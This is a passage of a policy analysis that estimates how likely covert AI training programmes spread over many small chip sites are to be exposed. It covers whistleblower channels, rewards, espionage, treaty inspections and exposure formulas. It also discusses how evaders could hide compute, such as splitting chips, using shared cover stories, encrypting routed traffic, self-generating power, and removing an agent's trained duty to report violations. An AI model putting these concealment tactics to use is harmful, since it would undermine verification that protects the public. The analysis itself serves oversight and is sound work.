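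Most of these protections depend on the government that the whistleblower has accused. Asylum doesn't, but the whistleblower has to leave the country first. The draft also makes mistreating a whistleblower a separate violation, so arresting a technician could give other countries a second reason to investigate if they heard about the arrest.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for insiders to talk to inspectors safely. It points out that encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer is compromised or whose desk is on camera. Employers would instead regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building secured by the inspecting side, where each person would talk to inspectors in private. Every visit would last equally long, so the employer couldn't tell from its length who had reported something. Inspectors could ask only about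 agreed subjects, which would protect trade secrets.

Sending every employee would be impractical for the largest suppliers, some of which have about 100,000, so Baker and colleagues would focus on the most relevant staff. An employer might leave out some of these staff or send impostors. Inspectors could check names against publications and social media, and test whether people know what their jobs require. The impostors could also become whistleblowers.

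A worker can help expose undeclared computing without knowing that anyone has broken a rule. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, employees privately compare their employer's declarations with what they have seen at work. Those who might notice a mismatch include researchers, builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and administrators who handle purchases or contracts.

This works less well for sites of 16 chips, because an honest owner doesn't have to declare a site that small either, so a guard learns nothing from finding that the building is missing from the register. A technician who services 25 such rooms for the same employer learns much more, so inspectors should ask workers how many similar places they have visited as well as what is in them.

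The visits have a more basic weakness, since no employer would put a hidden programme's staff on the list. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for computing that uses thousands of chips, but they expect whistleblowing to remain useful when an evader splits those chips among smaller clusters. The draft treaty would partly fix the listing problem by having governments interview people who used to do restricted research and monitor where they work. It puts the number of researchers at leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough that someone might notice if several disappeared. There are far too many electricians and server technicians to follow in this way.

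If AI agents replace most researchers, fewer people will be left to report anything. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineering agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An evader could remove that training, but the people who did so would know about the violation. The requirement might work against a company that rents its AI agents, but it is less promising against a state that builds its own.

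### Paying for information

The usual model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their information helps it collect. Baker and colleagues report payments of about $600 million in 2023, which implies penalties of at least $2 billion. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC paid about $255 million to 47 people and received more than 24,000 tips, over 14,000 of them from two people.

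The best-known evidence that rewards encourage insiders to come forward comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often lets them claim a share of the money the government recovers. In other industries they revealed 14%.

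Health care differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards, and the study could not include frauds that nobody discovered. Still, a threefold difference is hard to dismiss. In the same study, 82% of the employees whose names became known said that, as a result of speaking up, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. All these people lived under American law, so an analyst can infer little from the figures about workers in a foreign state's secret programme.

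Rewards have an advantage over hush money because a government pays only the people who talk, while an evader has to pay everyone who could. By the earlier count, the 101-site programme has 58 employees without guards. Matching a $10 million reward for each of them would cost $580 million, more than six times the price of the programme's hardware. A company would struggle to pay that, but a state can threaten its employees instead.

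The *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a bill before the US Congress, would apply the SEC's approach to chip smuggling. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The bill also includes confidentiality and protection from retaliation, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, written for a group that supports the bill. New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026) puts the reward at 10–30% of the fines collected.

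The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 20 May 2026, but it is not yet law. A House committee had approved a similar version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House does not appear to have voted on either version since. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the year-end defence package, but it is unclear whether this bill is among them. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

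The bill would reward someone who exposed a front company like the one in the Supermicro case, but not someone who reported an illegal training run on chips that a country already owned. Rahman therefore proposes a parallel programme to reward reports of unauthorised training. That programme could not simply copy the SEC's formula, because a foreign government that denies everything is unlikely to pay a fine that informants could share. Fines also take years to collect, and a tip is most useful before a two-year run has finished. A fixed payment soon after investigators confirm the tip would work better.

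The draft treaty does not include cash rewards. It mentions them as a possible addition but warns that governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

### Agents who don't volunteer

A foreign intelligence service can also approach insiders itself. It looks for people with access to secrets, gets to know them and tries to persuade them to help. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) discusses how AI will change this work. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research institute RAND, published the article in the CIA's journal.

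Agents are traditionally recruited through money, ideology, compromise (pressure over something they want to hide) or ego. Mulligan adds that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it. An appeal to help the West beat China may persuade some of them. Others care more about the danger to humanity and would need to hear that the United States will develop AI more carefully. Someone who would never answer an advertisement for whistleblowers might respond to a person who listened patiently and raised the concern that mattered to them.

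An intelligence service needs some idea whom to approach before it can recruit an agent. Nobody has a list of technicians who might be servicing secret computer rooms, though a list of missing AI researchers or unusual chip buyers would be a start. Recruited agents are therefore likely to be more useful for confirming a suspected programme than for discovering a hidden one.

AI is also making secret meetings riskier. Security services have long had more camera footage than they could watch, and Mulligan expects AI to search it for faces, odd routes and brief encounters. Software could examine an agent's movements weeks before and after a meeting. It would still struggle to distinguish a spy leaving a message in a discarded paper cup from people dropping litter, unless the security service already suspected the spy.

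Mulligan concludes that human sources will become more valuable, partly because AI will flood electronic channels with false information. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean they will become more common. If surveillance deters people from meeting foreign officers, any one employee could become less likely to expose a programme, even as each successful report becomes more valuable.

### Liars, planted informants and lie detectors

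Many of the best agents in intelligence history volunteered by walking into an embassy. But according to Mulligan, most people who do so are fantasists, frauds, planted informants or unhelpful. Some want money, and existing agents may invent reports after losing their access. AI makes fabrication easier, because a language model can supply a consistent life story, answer follow-up questions and help fake documents.

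Baker and colleagues propose discouraging invented allegations by paying informants only when investigators can independently confirm what they report. This would not stop a government from sending a false informant to learn what the other side already knows, or to direct inspectors to innocent buildings until nobody believes further tips.

Lie detectors might help if they worked well enough. Mulligan cites a system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98% accuracy, if interviewers screened 1,000 workers and five were hiding something, the system would probably catch all five but also accuse about 20 honest people. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them, but the AI Futures Project is counting on better ones.

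A tip about a computing site is easier to check than a claim about a leader's intentions, because it can include an address, photographs of the equipment and the chips' serial numbers. Investigators with access to leases and sales records can check these details without alerting the owner. Abroad, they may have only the address and a view of an ordinary building.

### From a tip to an inspection

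Once a government believes a tip, it can ask the suspected country to explain. Under the draft treaty, that country has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to clarify the matter. This could clear up an honest mistake, but it also gives a dishonest owner five days' warning, which the owner could use to move the hardware, since two servers would fit in a van.

The alternative is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place that another party suspects. The draft treaty requires access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until the inspectors get in, officials from a member country may watch the site and search anyone or anything that leaves it. This would close the gap Iraq used at Fallujah in 1991, when a convoy left by the back gate, but only if someone could reach the site in time.

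Two arms-control treaties offer precedents. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so Rahman is wrong to write that the two countries carried out 18 challenge inspections a year from 2011 to 2022. Inspectors visited only bases that the other side had declared. The inspections therefore show that rivals can accept frequent visits at short notice, but not that they would open any building on request.

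The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections almost anywhere in a member state. No country asked for one in the convention's first 28 years, despite several accusations of cheating. Governments may have feared revealing their sources, or being embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

| | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places open to inspection | Declared bases | Any place in a member state | Any suspected site |
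| Yearly limit | 18 by each side | None | 20 in each country |
| Who can block a request | Nobody, within the limit | Three-quarters of the executive council | Apparently any council member |
| Times used | 328 by both sides together | None in 28 years | Not in force |

The draft's rule on blocking inspections could make them useless against the countries that matter most. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose members MIRI describes as the United States and China. Read literally, this would let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes against it. A veto would still give the other side some information. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do.

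The limit of 20 inspections a year is also too low for a programme with many sites. Visiting 101 sites would take five years, 625 would take 31 and 2,880 would take 144. A coordinated sweep of the kind Rahman recommends would use up the year's allowance if it covered 20 sites, and a few planted tips could waste much of that allowance. The council could agree to raise the limit, or the treaty could count a sweep of connected sites as one inspection.

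### Proving that a small site broke the rules

Suppose inspectors enter a rented room and find 16 H100s, which the owner did not have to register. To prove a violation, the inspectors need to show what the chips were doing or link them to other chips.

Proving that the discovered site itself broke the rules may be easier than it sounds. Sixteen H100s need only about a week to complete a training run large enough to require supervision under the draft. If records on the machines show a month of unsupervised training, the owner has broken the rules whether or not other sites exist. But the owner may say the chips were running a finished model or doing ordinary scientific work, and the records may be unreadable or missing.

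A copy of the model would be better evidence. Each site in a distributed run normally holds all or part of the model, so inspectors might find a model that the chips in the room could not have produced alone. The 101-site run in Rahman's table uses about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take 16 H100s roughly 40 years. The owner could reply that the model came from the internet, but that explanation would look weak if investigators compared it with published models and found no match.

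Internet traffic is less revealing. Rahman calculates that a site could take part in a large run with a connection slower than the average American household's. The data would be encrypted, and the site could route it through intermediaries to hide its destination. Inspectors would have a better chance of linking one site to the rest by examining its machines than by monitoring its traffic from outside.

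Purchase and maintenance records can also lead inspectors to other sites. Unlike the investigators in the smuggling cases, inspectors who have found a site can trace serial numbers back to a buyer and then to the rest of the order. If one buyer took 1,616 chips and 16 are in the room, someone has to account for the other 1,600. The lease and the technician's travel records may help inspectors find more rooms. These leads could make the linkage probability high, but a state can refuse to hand over the records, and a chip that left the factory before tracking began may have no useful history.

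Finding more rooms also strengthens the case that a hidden programme exists. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of such a programme in some country at 1%, and that an unexplained room of chips is five times as likely to come to light if the programme exists. Finding one room raises the chance to about 5%, two to 20% and three to 56%. This calculation treats each room as separate evidence, but three rooms that belong to one careless company should count for little more than one.

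Baker and colleagues list several ways for the inspecting side to respond when the evidence remains ambiguous. It can ask for an explanation, focus its investigators on the suspicious organisation, or seek more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the other country switch off some or all of its AI computing while the investigation continues. That would stop cheating in declared data centres, but the people running a hidden programme would ignore the order.

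They also suggest partial penalties, to deter a country from committing many violations that are each too uncertain to punish. A programme split across small sites fits that description. Other governments could impose a limited penalty after finding a third unexplained room, without waiting for proof about any one of them. This would sometimes punish a country whose companies merely keep bad records, so the penalty would have to be small enough to reverse.

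## A worked estimate for 101, 625 and 2,880 sites

Suppose a government suspects that another country is training a large AI model on chips spread over many small rooms, and asks an analyst how likely the programme is to be exposed within two years. The analyst doesn't know how many rooms there are, so they try Rahman's scenarios of 101, 625 and 2,880 sites. In the table, a "measured" value was counted directly, an "inferred" value was calculated from other evidence, and an "assumed" value is a judgement.

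| Input | Working value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | One per 50,000 chip-hours | Measured | Meta's record on one large cluster |
| Sites, N | 101, 625 or 2,880 | Inferred | A simulator |
| Staff, S | 58, 132 or 252 with travelling crews | Inferred | The footprint count, with a guessed central team of 50 |
| Disclosures per person who understands the purpose, p | 100 per million a year | Inferred | Three exposed programmes, giving 40 to 370 |
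| Common causes, g | 5% a year | Inferred | Nine historical programmes |
| Duration, T | 2 years | Assumed | About the longest run worth attempting |
| Exposure or discovery rate per site, h | 0.1% a year | Assumed | None |
| Linkage probability, q | 10% | Assumed | None |

Nobody has measured h for AI sites. The only measured input is the breakdown rate, which hardly affects the answer because it changes only the number of technicians.

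### Starting with the sites

The simplest estimate assumes that sites are exposed independently and that exposing one exposes the whole programme. The probability of exposure within time T is then 1 − exp(−NhT), where N is the number of sites and h is the rate of exposure per site. The table uses this formula with T set to two years.

| Exposure rate per site | 101 sites | 625 sites | 2,880 sites |
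|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% a year | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| 0.01% a year | 2.0% | 12% | 44% |
| 0.1% a year | 18% | 71% | 99.7% |
| 1% a year | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The largest programme, with 2,880 sites, is almost certain to be exposed if h is 0.1% a year, but will probably stay secret if h is 0.001%. Either estimate mostly reflects a guess about h.

### Starting with the people

Estimating the risk from the number of staff gives a different result, which depends on whether the sites have guards. The next table uses the historical rates of 4 to 37 disclosures per million person-years for everyone on the payroll, and 40 to 370 for people who understand the purpose.

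| Sites | Travelling crews who all understand | Round-the-clock guards, few of whom understand | Round-the-clock guards who all understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.5–4% | 0.5–4% | 5–35% |
| 625 | 1–9% | 3–22% | 24–92% |
| 2,880 | 2–17% | 11–68% | 70% to nearly 100% |

At 101 sites, the first two columns match because adding guards multiplies the staff by ten, while the payroll rate is a tenth of the other rate. At 2,880 sites, adding guards makes exposure several times as likely, even if most of them don't know what they are guarding.

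With travelling crews, the largest programme has at most a 17% chance of exposure by its staff, but the site formula gave 99.7%. The difference would have to come mostly from people outside the programme. The footprint count gave each site five outside contacts, such as a landlord and an electrician. For each site to have a 0.1% exposure rate a year, each contact would have to expose the programme at a rate of 200 per million a year, twice the working rate for technicians who understand the purpose. That seems too high for a landlord who knows only that a tenant uses a lot of power.

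A rate of 0.1% is more believable as the chance that an outsider finds a site at all.

### One formula for all three routes

The analyst can now add up the risks from common causes, staff and discovered sites:

P = 1 − exp(−(g + pS + qNh)T)

From here on, h is the yearly chance that an outsider finds a given site, and q is the fraction of those discoveries that exposes the programme. This fraction does not apply to disclosures by staff, because a technician who understands the purpose can explain it.

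The historical cases give a rough value for g. Foreign agents exposed two of the nine programmes, Al Kibar and Minzadehei, through unwitting insiders. The nine stayed hidden from foreign governments for roughly 40 years in total, which makes one such event every 20 years, or 5% a year. This is probably too high, since the list includes only programmes that somebody exposed. g excludes insiders who chose to talk, because pS already includes them.

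With the working values, the chance of exposure within two years is 12% for 101 sites, 22% for 625 and 52% for 2,880. Common causes account for about three-quarters of the yearly risk in the smallest programme, while discovered sites account for nearly four-fifths in the largest. The largest programme is therefore only about four times as likely to be exposed as the smallest, although it has more than 28 times as many sites.

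### Which input moves the answer most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their working values.

| Input changed | Range | 101 sites | 625 sites | 2,880 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% | 22% | 52% |
| Discovery rate per site, h | 0.001–1% a year | 11–27% | 12–75% | 14–99.7% |
| Linkage probability, q | 1–100% | 11–27% | 13–75% | 19–99.7% |
| Common causes, g | 1–20% a year | 5–35% | 16–42% | 48–64% |
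| Disclosure rate per person, p | 40–370 per million | 12–15% | 21–28% | 50–58% |
| Guards at every site | As talkative as technicians | 21% | 60% | 98% |

For 625 or 2,880 sites, the discovery rate h matters most, closely followed by the linkage probability q. The formula uses only their product, so better evidence about h helps little if q is still unconstrained. For 101 sites, common causes matter most, so an analyst would learn more from studying the planners than from counting rooms.

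These rankings depend on the ranges, and h has the widest range because the least is known about it. Allison and Herzog distinguish randomness in the world from ignorance about how the world works, and find that ignorance is the bigger problem in forecasting hidden nuclear programmes. It is the bigger problem here too, so the 22% for 625 sites describes the analyst's uncertainty, not the share of such programmes that have been exposed.

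The guess of 50 people in the central team may be too low. Baker and colleagues found that developers publicly listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists use different definitions and leave out data-centre staff. With a central team of 287, the 101-site programme's risk rises from 12% to 16%. A covert team that copies known methods, or has AI agents do much of the work, might need far fewer people than GPT-4 did.

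Stopping a 625-site programme after six months instead of two years reduces its chance of exposure from 22% to 6%, though it completes only a quarter of the computation. Rahman finds that even six-month runs would far exceed the relevant legal thresholds, so an analyst can't assume that every evader needs the full two years.

Regulators can also change N. Barnett suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if a memory limit proves insufficient, though this would require more intrusive tracking. The memory limit alone would raise the number of sites needed for a model of equal quality from 101 to about 500. With the working values, that raises the chance of exposure from 12% to about 20%. The increase is modest because common causes stay the same.

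### Three settings

The working values describe a state with strong internal security. The next table compares that state with a private firm in an open society, and with the same state under an agreement that allows inspections and protects people who report violations. All three cases assume travelling crews and two years of operation.

| | Private firm, open society | State with strong security | Same state under an agreement |
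|---|---|---|---|
| Common causes, g | 20% a year | 5% a year | 5% a year |
| Disclosures per person, p | 1,000 per million | 100 per million | 300 per million |
| Discovery rate per site, h | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.1% a year |
| Linkage probability, q | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| **Exposure, 101 sites** | 78% | 12% | 21% |
| **Exposure, 625 sites** | 99.9% | 22% | 55% |
| **Exposure, 2,880 sites** | Over 99.9% | 52% | 96% |

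The firm's values are mostly assumptions. Its workers can report it more safely than a state's workers can, so p is about four times Grimes's highest estimate. The discovery rate of 1% is far below the rate for Malaysia's illegal mining sites (0.5 to 1 a year), because the firm would pay for its electricity.

The firm's common-cause rate includes the risk from buying chips. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light. If that quarter were detected within two years, chip purchases would add about 14% a year to the 5% from other common causes. Rahman, by contrast, considers purchases on this scale easy to detect when private buyers make them in market economies. Rahman compares the problem to detecting people who split bank transactions into small amounts to avoid reporting rules, which investigators already look for.

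For the state, an agreement changes what happens after someone finds a room. Inspectors could examine the machines and trace serial numbers, so q rises from 10% to 50%. Protected channels might triple the rate at which staff talk, though Rahman rates them low against states, which suggests a smaller increase. The discovery rate stays at 0.1% because inspectors can only visit rooms that someone has already noticed, and Scher and colleagues expect the treaty body to rely mainly on member states for intelligence.

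The gain nearly disappears if the state can block inspections. With q back at 10%, the three results under the agreement fall to 14%, 26% and 56%, hardly better than with no agreement. The draft treaty's apparent veto is therefore a bigger problem for inspectors than its limit of 20 inspections a year. Outsiders would find only about six of the 2,880 sites in two years, so the limit would matter mainly if inspectors wanted to inspect the rest.

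### The same computation in one building

A planner could also put the chips in one hidden building, which would have stronger physical signs but fewer witnesses. Scattered chips are less efficient, so in the smallest scenario the building would need about 420 chips instead of 1,616.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, somewhat above the 1 kilowatt used earlier. The table uses the 1.3-kilowatt figure to estimate the building's power draw. The last three columns show how many times a year, on average, outsiders would have to find the building for it to be as risky as the small sites. Finding the building exposes the whole programme, so the building's linkage probability is 100%.

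| Small sites | H100-equivalents in one building | Power | Break-even rate: firm | Break-even rate: state | Break-even rate: state under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 420 | 0.5 MW | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 625 | 1,500 | 2 MW | 3.2 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 2,880 | 20,000 | 25 MW | 15 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

A 25-megawatt building is hard to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that even 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers would stand out on a building that size, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have any, compared with 43% of larger ones. Searchers also have few sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

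Without an agreement, a state with strong security might therefore gain by splitting the largest programme. Satellites could plausibly find a 25-megawatt building at a rate above 0.3 a year, unless the state worked hard to conceal it. Monitoring the grid might not help, because the state could generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that military reactors already produce enough electricity for a site of this size.

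Splitting the computing across 625 sites looks like a mistake for a planner who cares only about secrecy. Equipment like a hospital's can cool a single 2-megawatt building, and foreign agencies would have to find that building at a rate of about 7% a year for the 625 rooms to be safer. The result for 101 sites is too close to call. For a firm, one building is probably safer at every size, since even if satellites found it within a few weeks or months, the detection rate would be below 15 a year.

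Four single plants in the historical table (Al Kibar, Natanz, Fordow and Minzadehei) stayed hidden for about 12 years in total, or one exposure every three years. This rate probably overstates the risk for single sites, because the table contains only exposed plants and because at least two of the four came to light through people connected with them, a risk that g covers here.

Splitting also requires 2.4 to 6.6 times as many chips in these scenarios. Rahman argues that this makes a chip registry especially effective against distributed training. The break-even rates don't account for the extra chips, so they make splitting look somewhat safer than it is.

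The comparison changes again if the planner wants an equally good model rather than equal computation. Small sites can hold only small models, and training a small model for too long wastes computation. One medium-sized building with about 5,700 chips could therefore produce a model as good as the one from the 2,880-site run. It would draw about 7 megawatts, below the level at which satellites reliably identify data centres. An analyst who looks only for thousands of small rooms could miss it.

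### Errors that mislead the analyst

Estimates very close to 100% often come from treating sites as independent. Suppose every site uses the same cover story, which either fools outsiders everywhere or doubles their chance of finding each site. If the two cases are equally likely, each site's average chance of discovery is still 0.1% a year. But the chance that outsiders find at least one of 2,880 sites within two years drops from 99.7% to 50%, and adding more sites with the same cover can't raise it above 50%. The analyst should check what the sites share before multiplying probabilities.

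An estimate that counts only the people who know the purpose barely changes as sites are added. With travelling crews, going from 101 to 2,880 sites adds 194 employees but almost 14,000 outside contacts. Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders, so an analyst who applies it to the staff list will miss people like the logistics worker in Operation Gatekeeper.

Silence is strong evidence that no programme exists only where someone would probably have spoken. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% suspicion that a 625-site programme exists and hears nothing for two years. The suspicion should fall to about 0.01% for the private firm, but only to 8% for the state with strong security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that covert AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint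 and the research needs relatively few chips. A year without reports from a closed country is therefore even weaker evidence of absence than it was for Iraq in 1990.

The last error, treating the discovery of a site as proof of a violation, tacitly assumes a linkage probability of 100%. In the strong state, outsiders have a 71% chance of finding at least one of 625 sites within two years, but only a 12% chance of exposing the programme that way. They are even less likely to obtain proof that would persuade other governments.

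Most buildings that look suspicious will also have nothing to do with the programme. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and sites of 16 chips are smaller than any of these. Suppose investigators screen the 625 hidden sites and a million ordinary buildings with a method that is right 99% of the time. They would flag about 620 of the hidden sites and roughly 10,000 of the ordinary buildings. About one flagged building in 17 would be a hidden site, and the investigators would still have to show what its chips had been used for.
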